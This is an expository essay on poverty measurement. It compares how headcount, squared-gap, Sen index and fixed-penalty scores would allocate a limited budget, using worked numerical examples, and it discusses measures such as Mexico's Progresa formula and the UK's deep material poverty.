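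Bourguignon and Fields worked out the best use of a limited budget for every power. Applying their results to the six-person case with 80 units gives the following.

| Power | Best use of 80 units |
|---|---|
| 0 | Lift the people at 95, 90, 80 and 60 to the line |
| 1 | Any plan that spends all 80 units and takes nobody above the line |
| Anything above 1 | Raise the people at 30 and 10 to 60 each |

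Scoring rules that raise each person's shortfall to a power between 0 and 1 also favour the richest of the poor, because the last point gained before reaching the line counts for more than any earlier one.

To stop triage, a score therefore has to give extra weight to people who are worse off, as well as count how far below the line they are. Counting depth alone does not distinguish between the plans in the middle row, because the total gap falls by 80 under each of them.

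Foster and colleagues give an example from research on small loans to the poor. One lender supports itself and can reach only people at 90% of the poverty line. Another needs a subsidy but reaches people at 50% of it. If both raise their clients' incomes by the same small amount, neither changes the headcount and both reduce the total gap equally, but the subsidized lender reduces the squared-gap measure five times as much. A donor who looked only at the headcount and the total gap would see no benefit from the subsidy.

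The squared-gap rule also has a weakness. In the six-person case, it gives nothing to the people at 95 and 90, although 15 of the 80 units would bring both to the line. Someone who thinks having enough matters in itself, as most sufficientarians do, would also want the score to count how many people reach the line.

### Sen's index

Sen's own measure combines the number of poor people with the depth of their poverty. It starts from a weighted sum of gaps, in which the weights depend on rank. If *q* people are below the line, the poorest person's gap has a weight of *q*, the next poorest person's has a weight of *q* − 1, and so on down to 1. Sen then scaled the sum so that, if all poor people had the same income, the index would equal the headcount ratio multiplied by their average gap as a share of the line. For a large number of poor people, this gives

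*S* = *H*[*I* + (1 − *I*)*G*],

where *H* is the headcount ratio, *I* is the average gap among the poor as a share of the line, and *G* is the Gini coefficient of their incomes.

Bourguignon and Fields show that the best plan by this index may help only the richest of the poor, only the poorest, or some of each, depending on the budget and the incomes. In their example of a mixed plan, 10 people out of 100 are below a line of $20. One has $0.10, eight have $10 and one has $19.90. The budget is $10.10, just enough to lift two people over the line.

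| Use of the $10.10 | People left below the line | Sen index |
|---|---|---|
| Lift the two richest of the poor | 8 | 0.0493 |
| Spend everything on the poorest | 10 | 0.0494 |
| Lift the richest and spend the rest on the poorest | 9 | 0.0450 |

The mixed plan wins because moving the first person across the line costs only 10 cents, while moving the second would cost $10. The allocator can instead use that $10 to bring the poorest person from almost nothing to slightly over $10.

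In the six-person case, however, triage gives the best result on the index. If we treat the levels as incomes, raising the people at 30 and 10 to 60 each produces an index of about 0.34. Lifting the four people nearest the line and giving the last five units to the person at 10 produces about 0.27, the lowest of any plan. Bourguignon and Fields explain why crossings lower the index so much. When someone just below the line crosses it, the index falls by roughly the average gap of all poor people, however small that person's own gap was. The squared-gap measure would barely fall in the same case.

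The Sen index can fall when a poorer person gives money to a richer one. Esposito and Lambert, in *A fourth ‘I’ of poverty?*, consider six people with $4, $7, $8, $9, $20 and $30, and a line of $10. The poorest person gives $1 to the person with $9, who reaches the line and no longer counts as poor. The index falls from 0.267 to 0.256, while the sum of squared gaps rises from 50 to 62. Sen had written in 1976 that the index would satisfy both of the conditions that the headcount fails, but in this case it violates the second. He later accepted that a fall in the number of poor people might sometimes make up for greater hardship among those who remain poor.

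### A fixed loss for being below the line

A scoring rule can value both depth and crossings more transparently by adding a fixed penalty for each person below the line. Fields and Bourguignon (1997), in *Discontinuous Losses from Poverty, Generalized Pα Measures, and Optimal Transfers*, separate the loss from being poor, which is the same for everyone below the line, from the loss from being poorer, which grows with the gap. The headcount includes only the first loss, and the squared-gap measure includes only the second.

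Some measures add up a loss for each person. The loss is zero at or above the line. Below the line, an extra unit of income reduces the loss more the poorer the recipient is. It has been proved that such a measure can favour a mixed plan only if the loss drops abruptly to zero at the line.

1. Suppose that the best plan brings Alice exactly to the line and raises Bob to a level below it.
2. Take a tiny amount from Alice and give it to Bob.
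3. Without a jump, Alice's loss rises by less than Bob's falls, because Bob is poorer. The change is an improvement, so the plan was not the best one after all.
4. With a jump, Alice incurs the whole fixed loss as soon as she drops below the line. Bob's tiny gain cannot make up for that, so the mixed plan can be the best.

Whether a jump is justified depends on what happens at the line. Fields and Bourguignon appeal to Adam Smith's remark that a labourer in most of Europe would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. On their reading, someone a penny short of the price of a shirt suffers the full shame. The economist Harold Watts took the opposite view in 1968, writing in a passage quoted by Esposito and Lambert that "poverty is not really a discrete condition".

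The shirt example is a good argument for a jump at the price of a shirt, but a weaker one for a jump at an official poverty line, because people need many different things and run short of them at different incomes. Fields and Bourguignon acknowledge that formal justifications for a jump are hard to find, and they let whoever uses the measure choose its size.

### A blended score for the six-person case

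Suppose we take the sum of squared gaps, add 1,000 for each person below the line, and prefer outcomes with a lower total. This is a numerical version of the kind of trade-off that Timmer's weighted view allows. The table shows the best way to spend 80 units for each possible number of people crossing the line.

| Plan | Sum of squared gaps | Blended score | Best if the penalty per person is |
|---|---|---|---|
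| Nobody crosses, bottom two raised to 60 | 5,325 | 11,325 | Below 387.5 |
| 95 crosses, bottom two raised to 57.5 | 5,712.5 | 10,712.5 | 387.5 to 800 |
| 95 and 90 cross, bottom two raised to 52.5 | 6,512.5 | 10,512.5 | 800 to 1,700 |
| 95, 90 and 80 cross, bottom two raised to 42.5 | 8,212.5 | 11,212.5 | 1,700 to 3,912.5 |
| 95, 90, 80 and 60 cross, five units for the person at 10 | 12,125 | 14,125 | Above 3,912.5 |

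With a penalty of 1,000, the best plan lifts the people at 95 and 90 to the line and gives the other 65 units to the people at 30 and 10. Compared with the squared-gap plan, the bottom two each end up 7.5 points lower, and two more people have enough. Lifting the person at 80 to the line too would leave the bottom two another 10 points lower each, which would raise the sum of squared gaps by 1,700 and reduce the penalties by only 1,000.

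Under the blend, a smaller share goes to the worst off when the budget is small. Five units reduce the score by 1,025 if they go to the person at 95, but by only 875 if they go to the person at 10, so the person at 95 gets them. With 15 units, the person at 95 still gets five and the person at 10 gets the other ten. With 80 units, about four-fifths of the budget goes to the bottom two. Fields and Bourguignon prove a general version of this result. If there are people arbitrarily close to the line, then under any measure of their kind with a jump, it is best to spend a small enough budget entirely on the richest of the poor.

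### Choosing the penalty

The last column of the table shows how strongly the result depends on the penalty. At 300 nobody crosses, and at 4,000 the blend leads to the same four crossings as the headcount rule. The idea of having enough doesn't determine which penalty is right. A city that adopts a blend has to decide how much extra hardship for the person at 10 it will accept for one more crossing, and officials who prefer a high count can get one by raising the penalty.

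Esposito and Lambert suggest choosing the penalty by asking which upward transfers should count as progress. Among upward transfers that lift someone to the line, the least harmful is always between the two people nearest it. In the six-person case, taking five points from the person at 90 to lift the person at 95 raises the sum of squared gaps by 100, so no such transfer counts as progress if the penalty is below 100. If the penalty is 10,000 or more, lifting someone to the line with points taken from any one poorer person always counts as progress, provided that nobody can fall below zero.

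With a penalty of 1,000, taking five points from the person at 10 to lift the person at 95 to the line counts as an improvement. The sum of squared gaps rises by 900, but one fewer person is below the line, which removes a penalty of 1,000. A penalty low enough to rule out every upward transfer would also be too low to produce any crossings with 80 units, because those start at a penalty of 387.5. Someone who wants the mixed plan but objects to taking from the poor has to add a separate ban on it, as Bourguignon and Fields did for the headcount.

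This doesn't make the blend incoherent. Many people think it is worse to take five points from someone in misery than to give five new points to somebody else.

### People who are hard to help

If a unit of help raises anyone by one point, as assumed so far, every power above 1 gives the same plan, so a power of 1.1 and a power of 10 are equally good for the worst off. Their plans differ when some people gain less from the same help than others.

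Suppose each unit raises the person at 10 by only half a point, perhaps because they have severe health problems, but raises everyone else by a full point. The best use of 80 units then depends on the power.

| Power | Units for the person at 10 | Their final level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 54 | 37 |
| No limit | 67 | 43 |

With a power of 2, half of the budget (40 units) goes to the person at 10 and raises their welfare by 20 points. The same 40 units would have given the people at 30 and 60 a total of 40 points. Whether giving them to the person at 10 is a good use of them depends on how much priority the worse off should have, which is not a purely technical question.

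If each unit raises the person at 10 by only a tenth of a point, the squared-gap rule gives them nothing, because the other people's gaps shrink much faster. A rule that puts the worst off first would still give that person all 80 units, raising them from 10 to 18 and leaving everyone else where they started. Raising the gaps to a very high power has much the same effect. The squared-gap rule is also a compromise here, since it favours the worst off even when helping them is quite inefficient, but not when help barely benefits them.

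### What officials have to know

Officials need more information to calculate a squared gap than a headcount, because they have to know how far below the line each person is, not only whether they are below it. This means finding out about people whose incomes are irregular or who have no fixed address.

But small errors often do less damage to a squared-gap plan than to a headcount plan. Suppose officials record the person at 30 as having 10. The squared-gap rule would then give 40 units to each of the bottom two, who would end up at 70 and 50 instead of 60 each. The true sum of squared gaps would be 5,525, only 200 more than with perfect information. If officials following a headcount plan record someone at 58 as having 60 and give them exactly 40 units, that person ends up at 98, still below the line.

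Officials can also do without data on individual incomes if people select themselves. Subramanian compares direct transfers with a public employment scheme in the population where incomes are spread evenly from 0 to 20. Direct transfers could bring everyone up to an income of at least 4.47 for 0.5 per head of population, but only if officials knew each person's income. An employment scheme with a wage of 4.47 would attract exactly the people earning less than that. It would cost twice as much, because it would pay each worker the whole wage instead of topping up their existing income.

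When officials know only which group each person belongs to, the squared-gap rule may not favour the group that contains the poorest person. Foster and colleagues report a result by the economist Ravi Kanbur that officials who make equal payments to everyone in a group reduce the squared-gap measure fastest by starting with the group that has the largest average gap. For example, if the line is at 100, a village with one person at 10 and one at 100 has a larger sum of squared gaps than a village with two people at 50 (8,100 against 5,000). But giving each person one unit reduces the first village's sum by 179 and the second's by 198, because the person at 100 has no gap to reduce.

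In some decisions the choice of measure hardly matters. Foster and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Paul Collier and David Dollar of how donors divided aid between countries. The actual division was far from the best one, which was about the same whether Collier and Dollar used the headcount, the average gap or the squared gap.

Squared gaps are also hard to explain. A poverty rate of 40% is easy to understand, but a squared-gap value of 0.25 means little on its own. Foster and colleagues quote a guide to poverty measurement on the difficulty of explaining such an index to a government minister. They discuss taking the square root as one remedy. For the six people at the start, this gives 0.50, the same score as if each of them were about 50 points below the line.

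### Official measures of depth

Governments have used gap measures despite these difficulties. According to Foster and colleagues, the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals tracked extreme poverty with both the headcount ratio and the average gap. Mexico's Progresa programme, launched in 1997, paid poor families on conditions such as taking their children for medical care. Its designers set out to minimize the squared-gap measure, and the formula appears in the law that established the programme.

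A more recent British measure, deep material poverty, sounds similar but works differently. A family is in deep material poverty if it lacks four or more of 13 essential items for financial reasons, according to the UK government's *Vulnerable and high risk groups*. This is one of two headline measures in the UK's child poverty strategy. The other, relative low income, counts children in households with less than 60% of the median income. In 2023/24, 4.5 million children were in relative low income and 2.0 million were in deep material poverty, according to the government's *Child poverty strategy evidence pack*.

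The new measure has advantages. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Child poverty* notes that it reflects pressures that income figures miss, such as high costs and debts. Surveys also tend to under-record income from benefits, which can make income poverty look more common than it is.

But deep material poverty is also a headcount, with a line set at more severe hardship. An agency scored on it alone would have a reason to concentrate on families that lack exactly four items, because gaining one would take their children out of the count.
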